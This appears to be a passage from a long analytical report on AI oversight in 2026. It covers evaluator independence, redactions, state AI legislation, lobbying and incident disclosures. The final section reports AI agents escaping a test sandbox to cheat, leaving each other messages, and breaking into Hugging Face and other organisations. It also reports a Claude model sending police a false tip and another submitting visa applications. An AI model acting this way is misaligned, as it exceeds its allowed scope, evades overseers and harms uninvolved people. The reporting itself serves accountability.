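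METR's readiness to criticise counts against capture, but one episode deserves a follow-up. Midway through the autumn assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as a lack of staff time or the sensitivity of the figures. But OpenAI's safety team and its managers had fallen out over this kind of number, which nobody outside the company could check. METR did disclose that Anthropic had dropped the check, so readers know to ask about it.

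### Whether redaction breeds suspicion

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

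The redaction terms for this assessment were broad and let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The work began two months before the October announcement, so the company may have agreed to the terms earlier. A later report will show whether the new arrangement limits redactions more tightly in practice.

Anthropic had redacted less in the past. METR (2025) reviewed the passages that Anthropic had cut from an earlier risk report and found the cuts justified on balance. Four companies, including Anthropic, then gave METR internal information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that, apart from a few cases it noted, they had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. The November cuts concerned a different subject, how the company speeds up its research, and such details are among the most valuable things a rival could learn. A suspicious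 reader could still see the cuts as Anthropic becoming more secretive as the findings became more awkward.

The redactions therefore reveal very little about Anthropic's motives. Evidence of rapid acceleration would help competitors, and it would also embarrass a company whose chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, so an honest company and an evasive one would both want to remove it. Under the reasoning used earlier for late reports, redaction is about equally likely in either case and should barely change anyone's estimate of Anthropic's honesty.

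Companies can also have innocent worries about evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Still, the incidents give companies a reason to limit what METR stores or publishes, even if they trust METR's staff.

Agreed disclosure rules prevent some of the guessing about what has been withheld. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Without that right, readers would not have known that anything important was missing, and METR's silence would have been as hard to interpret as that of former OpenAI employees who had signed exit agreements.

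The public still has to take METR's word for a lot. In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra wrote that readers should have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but not that they made the right call on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also shows which evaluators are competent and makes it harder for companies to get away with choosing "overly-friendly" ones. The November report falls short of this standard, although Anthropic, not METR, decided on the redactions.

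Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He also endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A subpoena would let people the company did not choose see the evidence. Other developers might also learn from it that whatever they show an evaluator can end up in Congress, and some would then show less.

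A milder option would be to let a second evaluator read the full report and say publicly whether the cuts were justified, as METR did for Anthropic's 2025 report. The second evaluator would not have to publish any secrets, and Anthropic would have an answer for people who suspect it of hiding something worse.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in a post called *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo tests whether models deceive the people who use and oversee them. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for studying how AI systems behave, and Goodfire is a company that tries to work out what is happening inside them.

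OpenAI already had a good record of working with outside testers. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic first overall but OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a range of outside testers. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

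Under the November agreements, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| **METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026** | The model, a version without safeguards and its raw reasoning | Approval of METR's post |
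| **METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026** | Internal data and staff, with employee-like access from October | Redactions, but no veto |
| **OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026** | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redactions and requests for delay |

METR's right to publish independently is a clear improvement on the Sol test, when it needed OpenAI's approval to publish. A fixed scope may also prevent quarrels, since OpenAI has less reason to wonder why an assessor is asking for something. But a problem that falls between two scopes may be no assessor's responsibility, as happened inside the FAA with the 737 MAX's flight-control software. The four organisations are more likely to avoid this if they can share what they learn.

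Delaying publication by a few weeks may let OpenAI fix a security hole before attackers read about it, but it could also hold back a warning until after the model it concerns is released. An assessor could guard against this by publishing the date it gave OpenAI its findings.

### Who pays, who gets hired and who can end access

METR depends on donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. The British AI Security Institute is among its funders, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If Anthropic ended METR's access to its models, METR would therefore keep most of its income but lose much of what it needs to do the work. METR acknowledges that its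 willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Other evaluators have closer financial ties. Anthropic's October announcement set the standard that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. One evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm that helps clients adopt AI. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money when its clients adopt Claude, so critics will find its favourable findings less convincing than METR's.

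Anthropic was one of Goodfire's investors in 2025, so OpenAI has given model access to an assessor partly owned by its competitor. Anthropic's stake was small and gives no reason to expect bias. But OpenAI's managers once suspected Toner of favouring Anthropic because of a few paragraphs in a paper, and in a future dispute they might find the investment harder to ignore.

People also move between these organisations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American government institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. One member of METR's team for the autumn assessment discussed a job with Anthropic and declined the offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

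If Makkai and Braithwaite's findings about nursing-home inspectors also apply to AI evaluators, evaluators' hopes of a future job deserve more attention than their past employment. A simple rule would bar evaluators from discussing jobs with a company while they are assessing it.

Companies can usually end their relationship with outside evaluators, and this matters more than money or jobs. The companies chose the evaluators and agreed the terms with them. An evaluator whose access depends on a contract may be able to insist on keeping that access until the contract ends, but can't insist on a new contract. Laws that require audits would change this, though companies may still get to choose their auditors.

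### A safe harbour for uninvited testers

Many researchers study AI models without an invitation, using ordinary accounts. Companies' terms of service often forbid tests these researchers need to run, such as trying to make a model produce dangerous instructions. Shayne Longpre and colleagues warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the risk of losing an account or facing a lawsuit discouraged useful research. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

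Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they acted in good faith and followed rules for disclosing what they found. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies can reasonably object that a researcher testing a model's safeguards looks just like a criminal in a computer log. Longpre and colleagues proposed that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, and that researchers should be able to appeal account suspensions. Companies would then not have to guess a stranger's intentions or be the only ones deciding who deserved protection.

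American law has offered little help. Supporters asked the government to exempt this kind of research from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office, which thought most of the researchers' difficulties came from other sources, such as the companies' terms of service.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Businesses that choose to adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to sue over it.

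Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. They also agree not to hold up publication of a finding for more than 30 business days, except in special circumstances. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

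A safe harbour for uninvited testers cannot replace the access that METR has at Anthropic. These testers see only what a customer sees, and could not have discovered that the private version of the August report was less confident than the public one. But companies do not choose them, and would find it harder to get rid of them all.

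## State AI laws, campaign money and accusations of capture

METR can study Anthropic's models only because Anthropic agreed to it, but legislators can make oversight compulsory. Since 2023, American companies, investors and advocacy groups have argued about how far legislators should go, and at least as much about each other's motives. Critics accuse companies that support a law of trying to shut out competitors, and companies that oppose one of putting profit before safety.

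OpenAI has been accused of both seeking regulation for its own benefit and resisting it. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was giving its models away, which a licensing system might have stopped. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California AI safety bill, and two of its former researchers complained that Altman had called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill.

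### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if their carelessness led to a catastrophe. Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it.

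Some opponents warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how criminals would use their models. Wiener called this false, because the criminal penalty was for lying to the state under oath. Opponents also pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tested AI systems and might profit from the bill's audits. A sister organisation of the center co-sponsored the bill. Hendrycks gave up his shares in the company and challenged the investors fighting the bill to do the same. This was the kind of costly signal Helen Toner's paper described, since someone who supported the bill for the money would have kept the shares.

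Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener changed it. It wanted the state to punish developers after a disaster instead of enforcing safety rules beforehand, and Wiener accepted many of its suggestions. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes Dario Amodei's letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, which called the new version "substantially improved" and said its benefits likely outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain of this. Some safety advocates thought Anthropic had weakened the bill, and others thought it had tried to save a bill that would otherwise fail. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

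Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which he based on the findings of a working group that Newsom had set up after the veto. It mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. KQED reported that large business and technology groups still opposed it. OpenAI said it did not oppose the bill but asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

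Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It later described the law as formalising practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow". A suspicious competitor would notice that Anthropic has to change very little to comply with such a law.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, got it through the legislature in June 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised that version as too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies, but Gounardes replied that the bill did not apply to them. In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed a softer version, closer to SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it.

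Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has consistently supported or opposed regulation. Anthropic has usually been more supportive, but it wanted SB 1047 weakened and disliked the first version of the RAISE Act. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI objected to AI provisions in Massachusetts that Anthropic supported in 2026, but it suggested that lawmakers there consider a requirement like one in an Illinois bill.

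### The campaign against Alex Bores

In August 2025 a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* lists Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, among its donors. The network wants light regulation of AI and argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American progress.

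It chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Some of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, the company Lonsdale co-founded. Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers, Newsday reported. Chester Bowles thought that most firms would obey wartime price controls if they saw the government punish a few offenders. Similarly, legislators who see one colleague attacked might decide that AI bills are not worth the trouble.

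Rival groups then defended Bores. Anthropic gave $20 million to one of them, Public First Action, which supports stronger AI safeguards. Early in the race, a poll by Public First Action put Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that Leading the Future had by then spent $1.95 million on attacks.

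By the primary on June 23, 2026, that figure had reached about $8 million. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* puts the total from AI groups at roughly $20 million, in what was then the second most expensive House primary on record. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* puts it at $27 million, including $19.26 million from pro-Bores groups with ties to Anthropic. Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to City & State (2026).

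Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warns against treating the result as a simple victory for AI money. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He was the retiring congressman's chosen successor, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. If AInauten's count is right, the groups supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, and he still lost.

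AI groups had spent more than $50 million across 35 elections by late June, with nearly $28 million coming from the "pro-safety" side and $22 million from the "pro-innovation" side. Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return. However, election results would not show the effect that Bores feared, because a legislator can decide not to sponsor an AI bill without leaving any record of the decision.

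The money on Bores's side raises a problem too. He wrote the RAISE Act before Anthropic funded anyone in the race, so its money cannot explain his views. But if he had won, he would have been writing rules in Congress for a company whose donation had helped pay for his campaign. He might then have found it harder to propose rules Anthropic disliked, or to convince others that he would.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

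In August 2025, as California's legislature was finishing SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a small advocacy group that had sponsored SB 1047 and was campaigning for SB 53. OpenAI wanted, among other things, his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53.

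NBC News found at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed. One was The Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston. OpenAI asked it for the names of its funders and for its communications about OpenAI's plan to restructure, including those with journalists and congressional offices.

The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit. After Calvin described them publicly in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had quickly filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether Musk had coordinated them. Encode and The Midas Project said Musk had not funded them.

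OpenAI's questions about Musk were reasonable. He owned a competing AI company, and he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in its early years. The institute also received a subpoena. If a competitor were secretly paying OpenAI's critics, the public would also want to know. But Encode's brief was ambiguous, because a group could agree with Musk about the restructuring without being connected to him.

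The request for messages about SB 53 is harder to justify. Musk had supported SB 1047, so OpenAI may have suspected that he was behind SB 53 too, but it could have asked Encode only for its communications with Musk. Lawyers in American lawsuits often ask for far more than they need, so the breadth of the request may have been routine. But to a group with a handful of staff, a demand for its conversations with legislators in the last weeks of a campaign looks like intimidation. As in a hostile attribution spiral, each side came away with more reason to distrust the other, because the critics would not hand over their documents and thought OpenAI was using its lawyers against them.

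The dispute also shows how vulnerable a third party in oversight can be. Under tripartism, groups like these would have the regulator's information and a right to sue. Encode and The Midas Project have neither, so they rely on publicity and on people willing to talk to them. A former OpenAI employee might stop talking after learning that the company had asked for records of such conversations, whatever OpenAI intended. Johnston also said insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of the subpoena.

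Both groups have since also opposed Anthropic. Calvin attacked its draft federal bill in October 2026, although Encode and Anthropic had supported the same legislation in Massachusetts. Johnston signed the November statement against the company. This is evidence against any suspicion that the two groups work for Anthropic, but it is of little use in judging suspicions about Musk, who competes with both companies.

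### What researchers know about capture in AI policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked what capture would look like in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts most often named these channels:

- **Agenda-setting** (15 of 17 interviews), or steering which problems policymakers discuss at all.
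- **Advocacy** (13), which includes ordinary lobbying.
- **Academic capture** (10), in which companies fund or otherwise shape the research that policymakers rely on.
- **Information management** (9), or controlling what policymakers get to know.
- **Cultural capture through status** (7), when officials defer to companies because they admire them.
- **Media capture** (7), or influence over how journalists cover AI.

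The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak or no regulation, or to regulation that put too much emphasis on some goals and too little on others. This differs from the popular charge that big AI companies want heavy regulation to keep out small ones. But the 17 interviews show only what some well-informed people believed. Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence that policy moved away from the public interest, which the study did not measure. The study also came out before the campaign groups existed.

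OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their lobbying spending since 2023. According to federal filings, OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic spent $280,000 and $720,000. In 2025 each spent around $3 million, compared with about $26 million for Meta. These totals do not show what the lobbyists asked for, including whether they wanted a bill strengthened or defeated.

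*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect capture in AI even without much lobbying. The technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, many of whom work for the companies.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more sceptical of one version of the charge, arguing that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. It is more concerned that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens could also try to sway a central AI regulator. A regulator that served these groups at the public's expense would also be captured, though not by the companies it oversees.

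### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Decoder reported that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. Clark found the attack perplexing and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

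The claim about responsibility is weak, because Wiener wrote SB 1047 without needing Anthropic's support and Anthropic's main contribution was making it milder. The claim about startups has problems too, because SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes similar limits in the framework for federal law that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, which would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta.

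A better version of the charge concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many startups build on them, and Anthropic has never released one. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting such models. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign, saying it did not want a ban. Masnick (2026) argued that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that made the models good. Rules that made open-weight models less useful would help Anthropic's business. They might also prevent misuse, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Nvidia has its own interest, because it sells the chips these models run on.

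Sacks, who had left the White House by then, repeated the accusation in August. Gavin Baker, an investor, had just said on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world" (Fortune (2026)). Baker was repeating what unnamed people had told him, so the remark is poor evidence of what Amodei thinks. Sacks invests in technology companies, so his motives are as open to question as Anthropic's.

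### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On October 16, 2026, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Safety advocates, who had often sided with Anthropic, were furious. They compared the bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency could suspend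 a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists further weaknesses:

- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Companies could choose and pay them, so evaluators might compete to offer the least demanding audit.
- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. The draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
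- State laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act would give way to the federal one, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. But Anthropic's draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Hashim thought the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on the risks of automated AI research.

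Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as a translation of the June framework into legal language and said it did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his defence at length. Cimino said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever did. The damage thresholds came from California law. Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws and was open to changing the thresholds.

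Mowshowitz answered that a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take the model down before arguing the case. According to Mowshowitz, the government had already done this to Anthropic's Fable 5, in an improvised and damaging way. Mowshowitz wanted a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court, and thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

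Anthropic also had a more specific reason to want a judge involved, because by October it had spent seven months in court against an administration that had tried to cut it off from much of its business. Hashim called the draft the work of a company that had been "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and wanted to protect itself. If so, the Pentagon dispute helped to start a second one, with safety advocates. Anthropic was defending itself against officials it had good reason to distrust, and the advocates took this as a sign that it no longer wanted strong regulation.

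That explains the court but not the evaluators. Letting evaluators certify themselves would not restrain a hostile president, and it would make things easier for every developer, including Anthropic.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and condemn its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic raised over $81 billion in the share sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

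*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the center's three charges. One is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage. Anthropic could honestly do both, since it has long argued that careful companies should lead because someone will build such systems anyway. But a company that only wanted to win would make the same argument.

The second charge, that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February 2026, is the best supported. The company dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on. The signatories say it did this "quietly", which is unfair because Anthropic published the new policy. Still, it withdrew a promise once keeping it might have become expensive. Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring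 that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency commitments, but the commitment to pause was in a separate, voluntary policy that the company could change. Distrust of Anthropic's voluntary promises is therefore at least partly warranted.

Finally, the center accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The changes to SB 1047 and the October draft support this, but Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 counts against it. The signatories' own phrase, "self-serving regulation", is vaguer, which allowed Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, to sign alongside Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants development of superintelligence stopped. Verdon might think Anthropic wants too much regulation, and Soares might think it wants too little.

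Some signatories compete with Anthropic or have worked with its competitors. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open-weight models, and Hendrycks has advised xAI. Many others, such as the mathematician Peter Scholze, have no obvious stake. Hendrycks said the danger was a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This accuses Anthropic of self-deception more than of lying. Self-deception is harder to disprove because any sincere statement from the company would be consistent with it.

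### Telling the readings apart

Almost every act in these disputes has both a selfish and a public-spirited explanation.

| Act | Selfish explanation | Public-spirited explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opposes SB 1047 | It wants to avoid lawsuits | One national law works better than fifty state ones |
| Anthropic endorses SB 53 | The law costs it little and binds its competitors | Competition would otherwise wear down safety work |
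| Anthropic's draft requires a court order to block a model | It wants to protect its own releases | Officials could block models for political reasons |
| Leading the Future attacks Bores | It wants to frighten other legislators | Conflicting state laws would hold back useful technology |

Positions are more informative when a company gives something up to hold them. Anthropic kept its two bans on military use and lost the Pentagon as a customer, which is good evidence that it meant them. It has not yet made a comparable sacrifice over regulation. One way to do so would be to support licensed evaluators whom it could not choose. OpenAI has said it prefers federal rules to state ones. It could show that this is more than a delaying tactic by backing a federal bill at least as strict as the state laws it would replace.

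It also helps to compare what a company says in public with what it asks for in private. In June Anthropic proposed that governments should be able to block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The confidential draft also required the risk to be imminent, which makes the power much narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson told *Politico* that the draft represented the June proposals. Drafting compromises may account for some of the gap. Cimino said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing a bill that doesn't constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level, though this was to explain the draft's treatment of state laws, not its narrow blocking power.

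The public could make this comparison only because someone leaked the draft. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and the amount it spent, but not which side it took or what wording it proposed. If companies had to publish any legislative text they gave lawmakers, critics would have less need to guess at their motives, and Anthropic's supporters and opponents could have argued about the evaluators months earlier.

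## Incident reports that led to investigations in Washington and Brussels

A company that reports its own failures gives its overseers information they might never have found and evidence they can use against it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each described AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, acting on real systems they should not have touched. By December the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, was investigating both companies, and the European Commission was questioning them.

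### What the companies disclosed

Developers test a model's hacking skills in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers that should have no route to the internet. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from one because they were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They left each other messages in a shared software store, reached the internet and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

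Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation.

OpenAI's fuller account in August disclosed that some of its staff had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July did not grasp what this meant and restarted the tests. OpenAI might have preferred to leave out this embarrassing detail, but that would have been risky because METR and Redwood Research were publishing their own investigation the same day.

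OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

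In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in Claude's conduct, and compared itself favourably with OpenAI. In September its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described Claude's actions as misaligned and added a fourth break-in, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found the missing records while preparing files for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The July account was too flattering, but Anthropic corrected it publicly within six weeks.

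On October 9 Anthropic published a third report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on lesser incidents. It says that some involved websites run by American government agencies, and that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Its instructions banned logging in and entering personal data, but did not mention forms.

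ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and never reached detectives. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

| Incident | Company found out | It told those affected | It told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July** | July 20 | By July 21 | July 21 |
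| **Claude models break into three organisations, from April** | July 24 | July 27, though it could not reach one | July 30 |
| **Claude sends police a false tip, July 18** | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 |

The delay in Philadelphia lasted 81 days. Anthropic did not know about the tip for 72 of them, which suggests weak monitoring but not concealment. The remaining nine days are ambiguous, much like the invented report on day twelve. Anthropic had needed only three days to contact the organisations that Claude hacked. It may have considered a harmless tip less urgent, or wanted to trace every affected agency first. It was also about to sell shares and still in court with the federal government, so a suspicious official could imagine a worse reason for the delay.

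### Washington's response

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, responded the day Anthropic briefed it. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes its statement, which condemned the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Besides the false tip, a Claude model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had hacked its systems.

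"Fraudulent" may be a fair word for a fake visa application, but it also implies an intent to deceive, and nothing published suggests that Anthropic had one. Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's memo about Anthropic's hostility, was one of the task force's co-chairs. Anthropic could easily have read the statement as a continuation of that dispute, though there is no evidence that Michael chose the wording.

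The task force also told all AI companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models". It did not say what counted as an incident, how soon "immediately" meant or what the penalty would be. These gaps could lead to more quarrels like the one over the nine days.

On October 14 the FTC, whose chair also helps lead the task force, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26, while Anthropic was presenting itself to investors, the FTC demanded that the company's executives testify. Anthropic had already warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety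 probe*).

The FTC acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. A company that advertises safe products while its own records show otherwise may be deceiving people, which would explain the interest in marketing. A false tip to the police does not fit the FTC's remit well, because the police are not Anthropic's customers. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually seeks an order requiring changes, and can fine the company for breaking that order.

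The October report probably did not start the FTC's inquiry, although the timing makes the subpoenas look like a punishment for the report. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the inquiry to the summer, though the report may have hurried it along. OpenAI received a subpoena similar in length to Anthropic's, and the FTC says it has demanded testimony from people at other companies too. So far, the FTC's treatment of Anthropic looks much more like ordinary law enforcement than the Pentagon's did.

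### The European Commission's questions

The European Union had invited AI companies to help write the rules it was now enforcing. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts led the drafting of the code from autumn 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. The code came out in July 2025. Companies that sign it can show more simply that they comply with the Act.

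Bringing civil society into the drafting somewhat resembles tripartism, but critics thought the companies had better access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained that developers had their own workshops with the experts in charge. Meta took part in the drafting but refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act itself. The lobbying watchdogs and Meta could both be partly right, because good access does not guarantee a company the text it wants.

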